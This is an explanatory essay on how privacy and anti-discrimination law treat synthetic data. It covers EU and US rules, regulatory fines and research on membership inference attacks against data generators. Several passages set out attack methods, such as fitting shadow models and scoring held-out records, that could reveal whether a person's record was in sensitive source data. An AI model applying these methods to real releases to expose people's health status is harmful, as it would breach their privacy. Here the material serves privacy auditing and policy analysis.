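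The Commission presented this as putting the Court's case law into the statute, but it went further on one point. Under the proposal, information would not become personal for a holder merely because a later recipient could identify the person. For example, a vendor that knows none of the clinic's patients might plan to sell the synthetic file to a buyer in patient 8's town. The vendor may be handling personal data on the EDPB's reading of the case law, but only the buyer would be under the Commission's wording.

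In a joint opinion in February 2026, the EDPB and the EDPS urged legislators not to adopt the change. They said it went beyond the Court's rulings and would narrow the concept of personal data.

The member states left it out of the negotiating position they announced on October 21 in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). According to White, in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, the position keeps the GDPR's existing definition and adds standards on pseudonymization. The Swedish business federation, Svenskt Näringsliv, called it a step in completely the wrong direction in *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler*.

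The Council still has to negotiate with the European Parliament, whose members have proposed more than 1,000 amendments, according to *Data Privacy Ranking* from the campaign site GDPR-OMNIBUS. The old definition stands for now. Keeping it doesn't reverse *EDPS v SRB*, because the Court ruled without the Commission's new wording. If the Council's position prevails, the same file can still be personal data for one holder and anonymous for another, but the rule about later recipients will stay closer to the EDPB's reading.

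### IQVIA's low risk score

On September 23, 2026, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, fined the health data company IQVIA €7 million for its handling of a database that the company called anonymous. The case concerned real patient records, not synthetic data. According to *Italy fines IQVIA €7M over health data of 1M patients* (Rijo, 2026), which draws on the decision, an add-on in family doctors' software extracted the records, and the doctors received their software subscriptions free in return. The database covered about a million patients of 800 doctors.

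Each patient had a code that stayed the same over time. According to the official summary, EDPB's *Italian DPA fines IQVIA EUR 7 000 000 for unlawful processing*, combining this code with details such as year of birth, sex, diagnoses, prescriptions and location made it possible to single patients out and potentially re-identify them. The database also contained directly identifying information about some 3,370 patients. Hennis (2026), in *Who Can Defend Your Anonymised Data?*, traces this to free-text fields, where doctors had typed details that the add-on did not remove.

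IQVIA had commissioned two assessments from a company in its own group, and both rated the risk low. One used k-anonymity, which checks that each record shares its values on chosen attributes with at least k − 1 others. The Garante replied that this test covers only some attributes, so a patient can still stand out on the rest. It also held that the ability to re-identify people is enough, whether or not the company intends to use it.

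IQVIA also tried to rely on *EDPS v SRB*. Hennis reports that the Garante refused to treat IQVIA as a mere recipient, because it had chosen the add-on, paid for it and owned the database. A company that designs the whole process can't claim that it only receives anonymous data. This reasoning would probably also apply to a company that collected patient records, fitted a generator to them and then claimed its synthetic output was anonymous in its own hands.

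In other respects the case has little bearing on synthetic data. A generator that invents separate patients attaches no permanent code to real ones, so the Garante's main finding would not apply. The free-text problem might still arise, since a language model trained on those notes could reproduce some of the names. Hennis also says the Garante treats data as personal if they fail any one of the tests for singling out, linkage and inference. That is stricter than the EDPB's draft, under which failing a criterion leads to more analysis. A company that follows the draft can't yet be sure that a national regulator will agree with its conclusion.

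The decision may not be final, since IQVIA reserved the right to appeal, according to Quotidiano Sanità's *La replica di Iqvia* (2026). The French regulator had already fined IQVIA's French subsidiary €5 million in May (CNIL, *Health data*, 2026). The regulator, too, rejected the company's claim to hold anonymous data, according to GRC Report's *France’s Privacy Regulator Calls IQVIA’s Bluff With €5 Million Health Data Fine*.

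### Uncertainty and expense

Critics of case-by-case review say it demands too much. *Anonymisation After SRB*, the first in a series of essays on the guidelines, welcomes the contextual approach but finds the framework too burdensome to simplify anything. A holder has to work out who might receive the data and what each of them knows, test the data, document the results and repeat the exercise as technology changes. It also has to guess how a regulator will judge the outcome.

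The essay's sequel, *Context Is Not a Loophole*, warns that if anonymization becomes too unattractive, organizations might stop attempting it and continue to use personal data under heavier and more opaque compliance arrangements. Patients would be worse off, because more people would be working with their real records.

Defenders can answer part of this. Under the simplified approach, the holder doesn't have to investigate recipients, and data that pass get something close to a safe harbor, though it depends on what the data reveal. The law firm SKW Schwarz (2026) thinks the guidelines make the law more practical and easier to apply. If the file fails the review, the clinic can still share it for research under the GDPR's ordinary rules, with a legal basis and suitable security.

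The reply is weaker for detailed data. A file with hundreds of columns will often fail the simplified approach because some combination of values will isolate someone. The holder must then go back to judging what recipients know, which small organizations will find hardest. The Board's word "insignificant" is also imprecise, so cautious and optimistic lawyers would treat a wide range of risks differently. Guidance specific to synthetic data, which Singapore and South Korea have issued, could narrow that range.

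Still, much of the expense comes from establishing facts that a class exemption would ignore. If the clinic has to spend money to find out whether its file exposes patient 8, exempting the file saves the money but leaves her just as exposed. Unless nearly all synthetic files turn out to be safe, it is better to make the reviews cheaper, for example by standardizing the comparison with and without a person's record and running it first on the patients most likely to stand out.

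## The case for keeping duties however the data were made

A synthetic file can pass the EDPB's test and still help someone treat people badly. Suppose the health-app company adjusts its generator so that patient 8 no longer stands out, then sells the output to a life insurer. The insurer sees that every woman in her thirties in the file has asthma, and raises its prices for all women in their thirties. Patient 2 and a woman of the same age who has never used the app both pay more, although the insurer would have drawn the same conclusion without patient 2's record.

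Case-by-case review deliberately allows such conclusions about groups, so supporters of the third position say the law should also consider how people use data. They think the duties to test a model for bias and to use records only as promised should apply whether the data came from patients or a generator.

But the insurer could have learned as much from a published table of asthma rates by age and sex. Harm to groups is therefore a weak reason to regulate synthetic files more strictly than ordinary statistics, and a better reason to regulate the insurer's pricing, whatever information went into it.

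### What the scholars propose

The legal scholars Gal and Lynskey (2023), in *Synthetic Data: Legal Implications of the Data-Generation Revolution*, accept that some of the problems they discuss also arise with collected data, but argue that synthetic data make them worse and make the reform of data governance more urgent. They want reforms that fit the particular features of synthetic data, rather than the existing rules applied unchanged.

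Ana Beduschi (2024), a law professor at the University of Exeter, criticizes the GDPR's division of all data into personal and non-personal. The GDPR's duties apply in full to personal data and not at all to the rest. According to the University of Exeter's *Clear guidelines needed for synthetic data to ensure transparency, accountability and fairness*, fully synthetic data are in principle exempt unless re-identification is possible, and nobody knows how much risk would bring them back under the law. Beduschi considers whether legislation should move beyond the two categories, and argues for clear guidelines on generating and processing synthetic data that put transparency, accountability and fairness first. Such guidelines could apply to both kinds of data, so less would depend on exactly where a regulator drew the line between them.

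In *Real Risks of Fake Data*, Whitney and Norman (2024) draw on one's experience building synthetic datasets to evaluate facial recognition and the other's at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC). They support synthetic data made from real data whose subjects properly consented, or created responsibly without such data, and they call for more research on reducing the risks. Neither their argument nor Beduschi's requires every privacy duty to apply to every synthetic file.

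### Consent that does not travel with the data

Companies often justify using people's data by citing their consent. Whitney and Norman worry that a generator makes it easy to get around the limits of that consent. Suppose the health-app company told its users it would use their records only to send medication reminders. It then fits a generator to the records and sells the output to a lender, which trains a credit model on it. The lender never holds a user's record, and nobody asked the users about credit scoring.

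The FTC polices broken promises like this one under a general ban on deceptive business practices. In several settlements it has made companies delete data they collected deceptively and the models they trained on it. Whitney and Norman's examples include Everalbum, a photo app, and Kurbo, a WeightWatchers app. They argue that this strengthened the deterrent, because a company that once risked a fairly small fine could now lose one of its main assets.

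To order deletion, the FTC has to trace which models came from which data. In the example, it would have to trace the users' records to the generator, then the synthetic file, then the lender's model. Whitney and Norman point out that some companies lack the internal records to do this even for ordinary datasets, and that each layer of derived data makes it harder. Utah's exemption would not itself stop the FTC, because a broken promise can be deceptive whether or not the output counts as personal data. But a lender that buys exempt data has less reason to ask where they came from.

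Most of this concern is about the source data. A law could address much of it by strictly enforcing the original promise when a company fits its generator, without placing any duty on the synthetic file. The concern is therefore less serious in the EU, which regulates fitting, than in Utah, where the company might rely on the exception for internal research.

### Many records from a few people

In a file of ten thousand records from the clinic's naive Bayes generator, about 1,250 would be copies of patient 8's row. Those copies would probably satisfy an auditor checking whether the file represents elderly women, but a diagnostic tool trained on them would treat all women her age as having porphyria.

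Whitney and Norman call this kind of problem "diversity-washing", meaning that synthetic data appear to fix a dataset's lack of diversity but do so only superficially. One of their examples is Microsoft's FaceSynthetics, which contains 100,000 synthetic people derived from 511 scans, nearly 200 people per scan. Only 30 of the scans were of Black men, and even fewer were of Black women. Varying the hair, expression and clothing produces more faces, but the range of Black men's faces still depends on those 30 scans.

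Their other example is software from the company Synthesis AI. When they asked it to assign race at random, it produced mostly white faces. The result looked diverse at first and had equal numbers of men and women, but the software lacked variations for Asian people, Middle Eastern people and Black women.

These are only two products, and both build faces largely from adjustable three-dimensional models, unlike a generator fitted to a table of records. They show that counting synthetic people is a poor way to check representation, but researchers would still need to measure how often fitted generators make systems less fair.

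### Rights without an identifiable person

Critics can reply that some privacy rights make little sense for invented people. Suppose patient 2 asks the lender to erase her data. If the lender has ten thousand records from the naive Bayes generator, about 1,875 of them describe women in their thirties with asthma, and none of those rows is hers. To remove her influence, someone would have to drop her record from the source data and refit the generator, which the lender can't do. Even to confirm that she was in the source data, the lender would need the real records that the synthetic file was meant to replace. Privacy statutes already allow for part of this objection. Utah's, for example, does not require a company to reidentify data to answer a request.

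The objection works well against rights of access and erasure for a file that really is anonymous, but not against duties that need no identifiable person, such as documenting the source data, keeping to a promised purpose or testing a model for bias. These duties are closer to what Beduschi's principles of transparency, accountability and fairness would require. The objection also doesn't apply to patient 8, whose row anyone can find.

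A second objection is that such duties would discourage useful data sharing. If a university had to handle the clinic's synthetic file exactly like the real one, the clinic would have little reason to make a synthetic version, and researchers would go without or ask for the real records. The law firm Baker McKenzie argues that regulators need a risk-based approach if they want companies to adopt synthetic data. Under that approach, an organization would have to show only that it had made re-identification sufficiently unlikely.

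Supporters can answer by tying duties to how the data are used. A university studying asthma would have few duties, while an insurer setting prices would have many. This seems right for bias, but it does not protect patient 8, because a rule about pricing insurance or training models would not cover a neighbor who reads her diagnosis in a public file. Use-based duties can therefore add to the identification test but can't replace it.

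### Article 10 of the EU's AI Act

Bias law already works largely the way the third position recommends. The EU's AI Act places most of its duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or score loan applicants. Article 10 requires the provider, the company that develops the system and puts it on the market, to examine its data for biases likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. The provider must also take steps to detect, prevent and correct these biases, and use data that sufficiently represent the people the system is for.

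The AI Act defines training data as data used to fit a system's learnable parameters, according to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The definition includes no condition on where the data came from. A provider that trains a hiring tool entirely on synthetic applicants must therefore examine that data for bias, just as it would examine data on real applicants.

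To check how a system treats an ethnic group, a provider usually needs to know who belongs to it. The GDPR tightly restricts the use of such information, along with health data and other "special categories". The AI Act makes an exception for detecting and correcting bias, but only where this is strictly necessary and the provider can't do it effectively with other data, "including synthetic or anonymised data". The provider must secure the sensitive data, not share them with other parties, delete them once it has corrected the bias, and record why other data were not enough.

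Synthetic data thus get preference on privacy grounds, but the provider's bias duties stay the same. The provider has to use a synthetic file if it reveals a bias as well as real records would, and may use real records if it doesn't.

It may be hard to tell which of these is true. The obvious way is to run the same bias test on both datasets, but the provider is not allowed to use the real sensitive data until it has reason to think the synthetic data inadequate. A hospital that lawfully holds the source data might be able to make the comparison and publish the result. A provider that bought only the synthetic file would have to rely on someone else's evidence.

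### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The Commission proposed its changes to the AI Act separately from those to the GDPR. The EU adopted the AI Act changes on July 8, 2026, as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), and they took effect on July 27. The GDPR proposal is still under negotiation.

The regulation moves the exception for sensitive data from Article 10 to a new Article 4a and extends it to companies that use high-risk systems and companies that develop or use other AI systems. The new article does not require these companies to look for bias. The EDPB and the EDPS had recommended in January that processing under the exception remain "strictly necessary", the National Law Review reported. The final text includes that condition and keeps the preference for synthetic or anonymized data.

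The regulation also sets later dates for the main duties. Article 10 will apply from December 2, 2027 to high-risk systems in listed areas such as hiring and credit, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices. A system already on the market by the relevant date is generally exempt unless its design later changes significantly, but providers and users of systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. Until December 2027, Article 10 does not require providers to check for bias, though they may use sensitive data to do so.

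### Discrimination law in the United States

Training data matter even less under US employment law. Suppose an employer screens job applicants with a model trained only on synthetic records, and the model passes 60% of men but 30% of women. Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, a rejected woman can bring a disparate-impact claim, which is based on a practice's unequal effects and requires no proof of intent to discriminate. The employer must then show that the screening is related to the job and necessary for the business. Even if it does, she can win by showing that the employer refused an alternative that would have served it as well with less effect on women.

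None of these steps depends on whether the training records described real people. Balancing its synthetic data between men and women might help the employer answer a separate charge of intentional discrimination, but it would not change the 60 and 30 figures. If retraining on a better-balanced synthetic file would have narrowed the gap without making the model less useful, the applicant could offer that as the alternative.

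In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority. An executive order can't repeal Title VII, so workers can still sue, but they are less likely to get the government's help.

Colorado has a more specific law on automated decisions, *Senate Bill 26-189*, which the governor signed in May 2026. It covers technology that processes personal data and materially influences a decision about someone in areas such as jobs, housing, lending, insurance and health care. A credit model trained only on synthetic data still processes personal data whenever it scores a real applicant, so it falls under the law.

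The bill replaced a 2024 act that would have placed more duties on developers but never took effect. Lowenstein Sandler, a law firm, says the old act would have required developers to disclose known discrimination risks to the attorney general and to the companies using their systems within 90 days of discovery. The new law relies more on notices, explanations and human review of adverse decisions. It leaves liability for discrimination in place, and using an automated system is no defense. A rejected applicant can sue both the developer and the company that used the system under the state's existing anti-discrimination law, and the court divides the fault between them.

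The law applies to decisions made from January 1, 2027. In May, Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) warned in *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* that a pending lawsuit by the AI company xAI might delay it, but on November 20 Zweifel-Keegan (2026) still gave the January date in *A view from DC*. The attorney general's office published interim draft rules in October. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, complains in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that businesses need more time. The office has offered only to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust.

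### What a privacy exemption does to bias oversight

A lender still has a duty not to discriminate under a privacy exemption like Utah's. To create an exemption from bias duties, lawmakers would have to change which systems the law covers or what counts as discrimination. Colorado's statute makes no exception for systems trained on synthetic data, and the AI Act's definition of training data doesn't exclude synthetic data.

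Investigators often learn of discrimination from information that privacy law makes companies produce. Some privacy laws require companies to assess risks beyond privacy. Virginia's, for example, requires an assessment when a company's profiling of people carries a foreseeable risk of unlawful disparate impact. In the EU, certain organizations that use high-risk AI must assess its effects on fundamental rights, and the amended AI Act lets them reuse parts of the data protection assessment that the GDPR requires.

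An exemption for synthetic data would leave some of these duties in place. A tool that scores real applicants processes their personal data, so the company using it may still have to assess that use. But privacy law would not require anyone to assess training on an exempt file, and a problem such as the 1,250 copies of patient 8 could easily go unnoticed. The AI Act's duties would catch some of these problems in high-risk systems, but many US companies have no similar duty.

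Access rights would also cover less. When a company trains a model on real customers' records, those customers can often ask what it holds about them, and several who compare answers might notice that its records on one group are poor. Nobody can make that request about synthetic customers. A rejected applicant in Colorado can ask for corrections to the personal data used in the decision about her, but correcting her own data won't show her what the model learned from other people's. Access requests are a clumsy way to find bias, so this loss is probably small.

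The loss of records about the source data matters more. Article 10 of the AI Act requires providers to address the origin of their data and, for personal data, the original purpose of collection. If a synthetic file is not personal data, the part about purpose may no longer apply, and a provider might name only the vendor as the file's origin. Colorado's law has a similar gap. A developer must describe the categories of data used to train its system, but it could argue that the source data trained only the generator, and then list just "synthetic health records."

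Suppose the lender's model rejects far too many elderly women. The source data may have included very few of them, the generator may have distorted their records, or the lender may have trained its model badly. An investigator who has only the synthetic file often can't tell which of these happened. The amended AI Act lets authorities that protect fundamental rights request documentation kept under the Act, but they can't obtain records that nobody made. A Colorado court would have the same difficulty dividing the fault. It might also find that the file's vendor is not a "developer", unless a training dataset counts as a component of the lender's system.

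Keeping the source data would help the investigator, but privacy law generally encourages companies to delete data they no longer need, and patient 8 is safer if the health-app company does so. The company could instead keep a short record of how many real people from each group were in its generator's training data. It should not publish exact numbers for small groups, because a count of one woman in her eighties would confirm that the porphyria row describes a single real person. An auditor bound to secrecy could see the exact count and judge from it how far to rely on the 1,250 rows.

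## Whether an attacker can tell who was in the source data

Everyone in an HIV registry has HIV, so an employer who works out that a job applicant's record is in the registry learns the applicant's diagnosis, even if the synthetic version has no diagnosis column. *Ensembling Membership Inference Attacks Against Tabular Generative Models* (Ward, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example, in which an insurer tests whether a new applicant was in the data behind a hospital's synthetic cancer dataset.

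The harm is limited because the attacker must already know the person's details. An insurer may well know an applicant's age, sex, address and blood pressure. If the file also gives tumor size, an insurer who knows that figure has little left to learn from the attack. An insurer who doesn't know it can ignore that column, but then has less information to use. The most worrying datasets contain routine details about people who were included for a sensitive reason.

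Researchers also use membership inference as a general test for leaks, because if synthetic data revealed nothing about whether a person's record was in the source data, it would also reveal nothing else that depends on that record.

### Fitting generators with and without the target

The EDPB's comparison removes one person from the source data and runs the generator again. An attacker can do something similar without having the source data, by practicing on records like them:

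1. The attacker collects records that resemble the source data, plus the record of the person in question (the target).
2. From these records the attacker makes many small datasets and adds the target to half of them.
3. The attacker fits the same kind of generator to each dataset and draws synthetic records from it. Researchers call these practice generators shadow models.
4. The attacker reduces each synthetic dataset to summary figures, such as averages, counts and correlations between columns, and trains a classifier to tell from them whether the target was included.
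5. Finally, the attacker applies the classifier to the real synthetic release.

Suppose an attacker knows seven of the clinic's patients, knows that the clinic uses the naive Bayes generator, and wants to find out whether patient 8 was the eighth. Shadow models fitted without her never produce porphyria, while those fitted with her produce it in one record out of eight. The attacker should therefore conclude that she was in the source data whenever porphyria appears. In a release of eight records, this rule flags her 66% of the time if she was in the source data (the true positive rate) and never if she wasn't (a false positive rate of zero).

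Patient 2 is harder to detect. Women in their thirties with asthma make up 19% of the output when her record is in the source data and 10% when it isn't. Suppose an attacker sees eight output records and guesses that she was in the source data if at least two of them fit that description. The attacker will guess this 46% of the time when she was in the data and 17% of the time when she wasn't. Her record affects the output even this much only because the clinic is so small.

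### The study that opened the debate

Stadler, Oprisanu and Troncoso (2022) used shadow models in *Synthetic Data – Anonymisation Groundhog Day*, which they called the first quantitative evaluation of how much privacy synthetic data add. They fitted generators to datasets of 1,000 records. Their attacker knew which generator the data holder had used and built ten shadow models from 10,000 similar records. The researchers chose five targets at random and five because they were outliers.

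The random targets were almost fully protected, but some of the outliers had no protection. Stadler and colleagues concluded that synthetic data are "far from the holy grail" of private data publishing. They found that the privacy gain was hard to predict and that synthetic data balanced privacy and usefulness no better than older anonymization methods.

Ten targets are enough to show that a generator can fail to protect someone, but not how often this happens. In *Synthetic Data: Revisiting the Privacy-Utility Trade-off*, Sarmin, Sarkar and colleagues (2024) objected that when Stadler and colleagues tested the attack on data without the target, those data contained no other outliers either. Any trace of an unusual person therefore revealed that the target was in the source data. When Sarmin and colleagues included other outliers among the non-members, the attacker's success dropped significantly.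 They also pointed out that the original study had tried k-anonymity, the older method, at only one setting. In their own comparison on Texas hospital data, synthetic data performed better than k-anonymity.

In the clinic example, the objection is that the patient could have been another woman in her eighties with porphyria. In a large city that is possible, so patient 8 might plausibly deny being the patient. In a small town where everyone knows of only one such woman, the original test is more accurate. The correction therefore lowers the estimated risk for people who are merely unusual, but does much less for someone who is the only plausible match.

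### Attacks that need no knowledge of the generator

A data holder can try to prevent shadow-model attacks by keeping its choice of generator secret. Other attacks don't require knowing the generator. They use the synthetic file and, usually, a reference sample of real people from the same population.

Attackers commonly look for places where the synthetic data are unusually dense, because generators tend to produce too many records close to the ones they were fitted to. If people like the target make up 3% of the synthetic file but 1% of the reference sample, the attacker has some reason to think the target was in the source data. One version of the attack takes the target's nearest neighbors from both datasets and counts how many are synthetic. Another tests whether adding the target to the reference sample would make the synthetic file much easier to explain. Without a reference sample,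 an attacker can only measure how close the nearest synthetic records are to the target, and can't tell whether the generator copied the target or the target is a common type of person.

These attacks produce false alarms even when the attacker has a reference sample. One in sixteen records from the clinic's naive Bayes generator describes a woman in her sixties with asthma, probably a far higher share than in the town as a whole. An attacker would suspect any such woman of being a patient, although the clinic has no patients who fit that description.

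Ward, Yang and colleagues compared eight attacks of this kind on nine generators and 57 datasets, repeating each combination five times. Their attacker had the synthetic data and a reference sample but knew nothing about the generator. They scored attacks mainly by AUC, the probability that an attack ranks a random member of the source data above a random non-member. Guessing scores 0.5. The most successful attack came first in only 16.2% of runs.

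They take this to mean that different attacks detect different kinds of leak, so a data holder who tests only one will underestimate the risk. But with eight attacks, each would win about 12.5% of the time by chance, so the result could also mean that many runs had little leakage to detect. Their second experiment suggests that at least some of the signal is real. A random combination of several attacks beat a random single attack on 90.6% of the synthetic datasets, which would be very unlikely if all the attacks did no better than chance.

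In a companion study, *Synth-MIA*, Ward, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured the size of the effect. Under the same assumptions about the attacker, they ran about a dozen attacks on 48 datasets and kept the best score on each. The average AUC for each generator ranged from 0.54 to 0.59, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. They also found that between 2% and 5% of members were "perfectly detectable", meaning that some attack ranked them above every non-member.

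Part of that second figure is probably due to chance, because a dataset of 1,000 records left only about 100 non-members to test against. An attack that scored people at random would rank about 1% of members above all 100 non-members, and the best of a dozen independent random attacks would reach about 3%. Only two generators, TabSyn at 4.3% and RealTabFormer at 5.3%, were clearly above that level on average. They were also the newest in the comparison and among those with the most realistic output.

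Smaller source datasets leaked more, although the relationship was weak and high scores by chance are also more common in small samples. Releasing two or three times as many synthetic records as real ones made little difference.

### The MIDST competition

The Vector Institute, a Canadian AI institute, ran a public contest called MIDST from December 2024 to February 2025. It set the same targets for everyone, because researchers who choose which generator to attack can be accused of picking an easy one. Shafieinejad, He and colleagues (2026) report in *MIDST Challenge at SaTML 2025* that 71 participants made more than 700 submissions.

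The organizers fitted diffusion models to samples of 20,000 transactions from a Czech bank. They gave contestants a list of transactions, half of which had been in the source data, and asked how likely each one was to have been included. They ranked entries by the share of source transactions correctly identified when 10% of the others were wrongly flagged, so random guessing would score 10%.

Contestants in the "black-box" tracks saw only the synthetic output and couldn't query the generator. Those in the "white-box" tracks also had the generator itself. One team, Tartan Federer, won all four tracks:

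| Track | Winner's true positive rate |
|---|---|
| Output only, one table | 25% |
| Output only, linked tables | 23% |
| Full access, one table | 46% |
| Full access, linked tables | 35% |

*Winning the MIDST Challenge* (Wu, Pang and colleagues, 2025) reports almost the same scores for the development phase, except that scores under full access were higher for linked tables than for one table. The winning team added noise to each transaction, measured how well the diffusion model removed it at several noise levels, and trained a small neural network to recognize the pattern typical of members. For the output-only tracks, they first fitted new diffusion models to the synthetic data.

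Full access to the generator clearly helped, which matters now that many vendors sell access to generators. A customer who can only draw records, though, has much less access than the white-box contestants did. Even the output-only contestants had help that few attackers outside the contest would have, because the organizers gave them 30 shadow models for each type of generator, along with the real transactions used to fit those models.

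The contest also measured whether an attacker could tell that a transaction was in the source data, which is slightly different from the risk to a person. The bank had about 5,300 clients with around a million transactions between them. Learning that one payment was in a sample of 20,000 tells the attacker little about the client, especially since the attacker had to know the payment's details first.

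### What a 22% detection rate means

*MIA-EPT* (German, Samira and colleagues, 2025) took second place in the output-only track for linked tables. The attack is based on the idea that a record the generator has memorized will be easier to predict from the generator's output. For each column, the attacker trains a separate model on the synthetic data to predict that column from the others. The attacker then hides one value at a time in the target's record and checks how well the models fill it in. A classifier trained on shadow models turns the pattern of errors into a membership score.

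The attacker doesn't need access to the generator, only its synthetic data, knowledge of its type, and some similar real records. In the team's own tests on ClavaDDPM, a generator for linked tables, the attack identified 22% of the records that were in the source data, at a 10% false positive rate. It identified 20% on TabDDPM and 15% on TabSyn. The official contest score was 20%.

How much an attacker learns from a flag depends on how likely the person was to be a member before being flagged. If that starting probability is p, the chance that a flagged person is a member is 0.22p / (0.22p + 0.10(1 − p)). The table applies this formula to 10,000 candidates.

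| Starting probability | Members flagged | Non-members flagged | Chance that a flagged person is a member |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1,100 | 500 | 69% |
| 10% | 220 | 900 | 20% |
| 1% | 22 | 990 | 2% |

The first row matches the contest, where half of the candidates were members. An insurer that checks ordinary applicants against a cancer registry is closer to the last row. The insurer would flag 1,012 people, of whom 990 were never in the registry. Even the best full-access attack in MIDST, which scored 46%, would raise a 1% probability of membership to only about 4%.

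An attacker who starts at 50% must already have good reason to suspect the target, for example because a colleague has seen her at a cancer clinic. A flag strengthens that suspicion, perhaps enough for an employer to act. The absence of a flag does little to rule anyone out, because a candidate who isn't flagged still has a 46% chance of being a member.

These figures support the case for an exemption more than one would expect from the phrase "successful attack". But they are averages over all the candidates, and an attack that reveals almost nothing about most people can still show that a few were in the source data. The contest allowed attackers to wrongly flag 10% of non-members, but an attacker who wants certainty can act only on the highest scores. At the clinic, an attacker with a 1% suspicion about patient 8 would become nearly certain after seeing porphyria in the output, if they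 could rule out anyone else with the disease.

This makes it hard to set one legal threshold for attack success. *A Linear Reconstruction Approach for Attribute Inference Attacks against Synthetic Data* (2023) notes that there is no consensus on how far an attack's accuracy must exceed 50% to count as a significant breach in practice. Since the EDPB's test covers every individual, a data holder would also have to report the results for the most exposed people separately.

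### Language models and very small datasets

A company with only a few dozen real records can't fit most generators well. It can instead paste the records into the prompt of a large pretrained model and ask for more like them. The model may then copy some of the real records into its output.

In *Risk In Context*, Byun, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested whether an attacker could tell who was in the source data, using synthetic data from two language models, GPT-4o-mini and LLaMA 3.3 70B, and from TabPFN v2, a model pretrained on tables. They gave each model 32 to 128 real rows from each of 35 datasets. The attacker had the synthetic rows and sometimes a reference sample, but no information about the generator.

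LLaMA leaked more than GPT-4o-mini or TabPFN. The best attack on each of its datasets caught an average of 18% of members at a false positive rate of 1%. The averages for GPT-4o-mini and TabPFN were 5% and 6%, about the same as for conventional generators. At LLaMA's rate, a flag would raise a 1% starting probability of membership to about 15%, compared with 2% for *MIA-EPT*. LLaMA's results varied a great deal between datasets, so its average combines some very bad releases with many fairly safe ones. All these models are now old, and newer ones may copy more of their source data or less.

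SMOTE, a much simpler method that makes each new record by blending two similar real ones, performed worst. Attackers identified 44% of the real records it had used, at the same false positive rate. A broad legal definition of synthetic data would probably cover SMOTE, since it produces records by algorithm. It would be odd for a law to treat its output the same as that of a generator that leaks a tenth as much.

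Rare records were again the most exposed. On the four datasets where LLaMA leaked most, the best attacks had an average AUC of 0.81 over all records and 0.98 over those with rare values. These datasets describe concrete, ship engines, solar flares and white wine, so the exact numbers may not carry over to patients, though the mechanism probably does. When Byun and colleagues showed LLaMA ten rows at a time, the AUC for rare records fell to 0.74, but the model also stopped producing many of the rare values and lost most of the correlations between columns.

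### When one person has many records

Hospitals and banks usually keep linked tables, with one row for each person and many more for that person's visits or payments. An audit that tests one row at a time may miss a leak that comes from all of a person's rows together. A patient's age and sex may be ordinary, and so may each of her prescriptions, but she may be the only patient with that combination of prescriptions.

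In *Finding Connections*, Ward, Wang and Cheng (2026) built an attack that compares each person's complete set of linked records with the sets in the synthetic data. The attacker had only the synthetic database and its layout, with no reference sample and no knowledge of the generator. They fitted three generators to 1,000 users from each of three datasets, then tested whether the attack could distinguish those users from an equal number of non-members.

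The attack found 15% of members without flagging any non-member when tested on California census data and a generator called RelDiff. The best single-table attack found none. The test included 1,000 non-members, so a random score would find only about 0.1% of members, too few for luck to explain the result. The real false positive rate may be above zero, but it is unlikely to be above 0.3%. If it is no higher than that, a flag on someone with a 1% starting chance of being a member would raise that chance to at least one in three.

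The same release looked slightly safer under the new attack by average measures, with an AUC of 0.64 compared with 0.67 for the single-table attack. An auditor who reported only the AUC would have preferred the weaker attack and missed about 150 people whom an attacker could pick out with confidence.

Leakage varied by generator and dataset. The attack found none in RelDiff's output on airline customers and almost none in the output of RealTabFormer, which reproduced the links between tables poorly. This variation makes it hard to defend a rule that exempts all synthetic datasets or one that exempts none. It also suggests that a data holder can't approve a generator on one dataset and assume it is safe to use on others.

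### Synthetic text

Free text, such as doctors' notes, seems to behave differently. In *The Canary's Echo*, Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues (2025) planted invented passages, known as canaries, in the text used to train a language model. They varied how often each canary appeared, then tried to tell from the model's synthetic text alone whether it had been in the training text. They conclude that synthetic text can leak significant information about the real text the model was trained on.

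An attacker with access to the model can detect strange passages most easily, because the model has to memorize them. Meeus and colleagues found that the reverse holds when the attacker has only the synthetic text. The stranger a canary (a passage planted in the source data to test for leaks), the less it influenced what the model wrote and the harder it was to detect. An unusual sentence in a patient's notes may therefore be safer in a published synthetic file than its rarity suggests, but it remains exposed to anyone who gets hold of the model. An auditor who plants only bizarre canaries would underestimate how much the synthetic text leaks.

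Canaries are also an artificial test, since the auditor decides how often to repeat them. Meeus and colleagues present such audits as a lower bound on the risk, and the same holds for the attacks on tables, because a failed attack shows only that one method failed.

### A vendor's defense

Vendors can reply that researchers often test generators without the protections of a commercial product. Sidorenko and Tiwald (2025), in *Privacy-Preserving Tabular Synthetic Data Generation Using TabularARGN*, tested the generator of their employer, MOSTLY AI, on a sample of 1,000 US census records. They chose the two records that looked most exposed and built 1,000 shadow models. Their attacker knew how the generator worked and had the complete source data, but didn't know whether the target had been included.

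With only the generator's standard safeguards against memorizing, the best attack reached an AUC of 0.635 and was right 60% of the time. MOSTLY AI's software can also merge categories that appear fewer than about five to eight times and trim extreme numbers. With that protection on, the same attack's AUC fell to 0.50, no better than guessing, and the other attacks mostly scored close to 0.50.

This is good evidence that some simple precautions work, even against an attacker who knows far more than most would. But the test covered only two people in one dataset, and the testers sell the product. The protection is also applied to one column at a time. In a large hospital, it would hide porphyria if only one patient had it, but it might not hide a man with breast cancer, because his sex and diagnosis are each common on their own. It also removes rare diseases from the file, which is a loss for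 research.

### How much an attacker would know

The studies differ widely in how much help they give the attacker. Ward, Wang and colleagues argue that audits should assume an attacker who doesn't know the generator, because a data holder can defeat shadow models by withholding the generator's details. Shadow models can also take a long time to fit. In the multi-table study, fitting RelDiff once took 48 hours on a high-end processor, and an attacker would have to fit it many times.

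Secrecy about how a synthetic file was made is a weak basis for a legal exemption. The number of popular generators is limited, and an attacker can try several. MOSTLY AI has published its generator as open-source software. Researchers who use a synthetic file often need to know how the holder made it to judge their own results. Regulators who want developers to document their data will also push for more disclosure.

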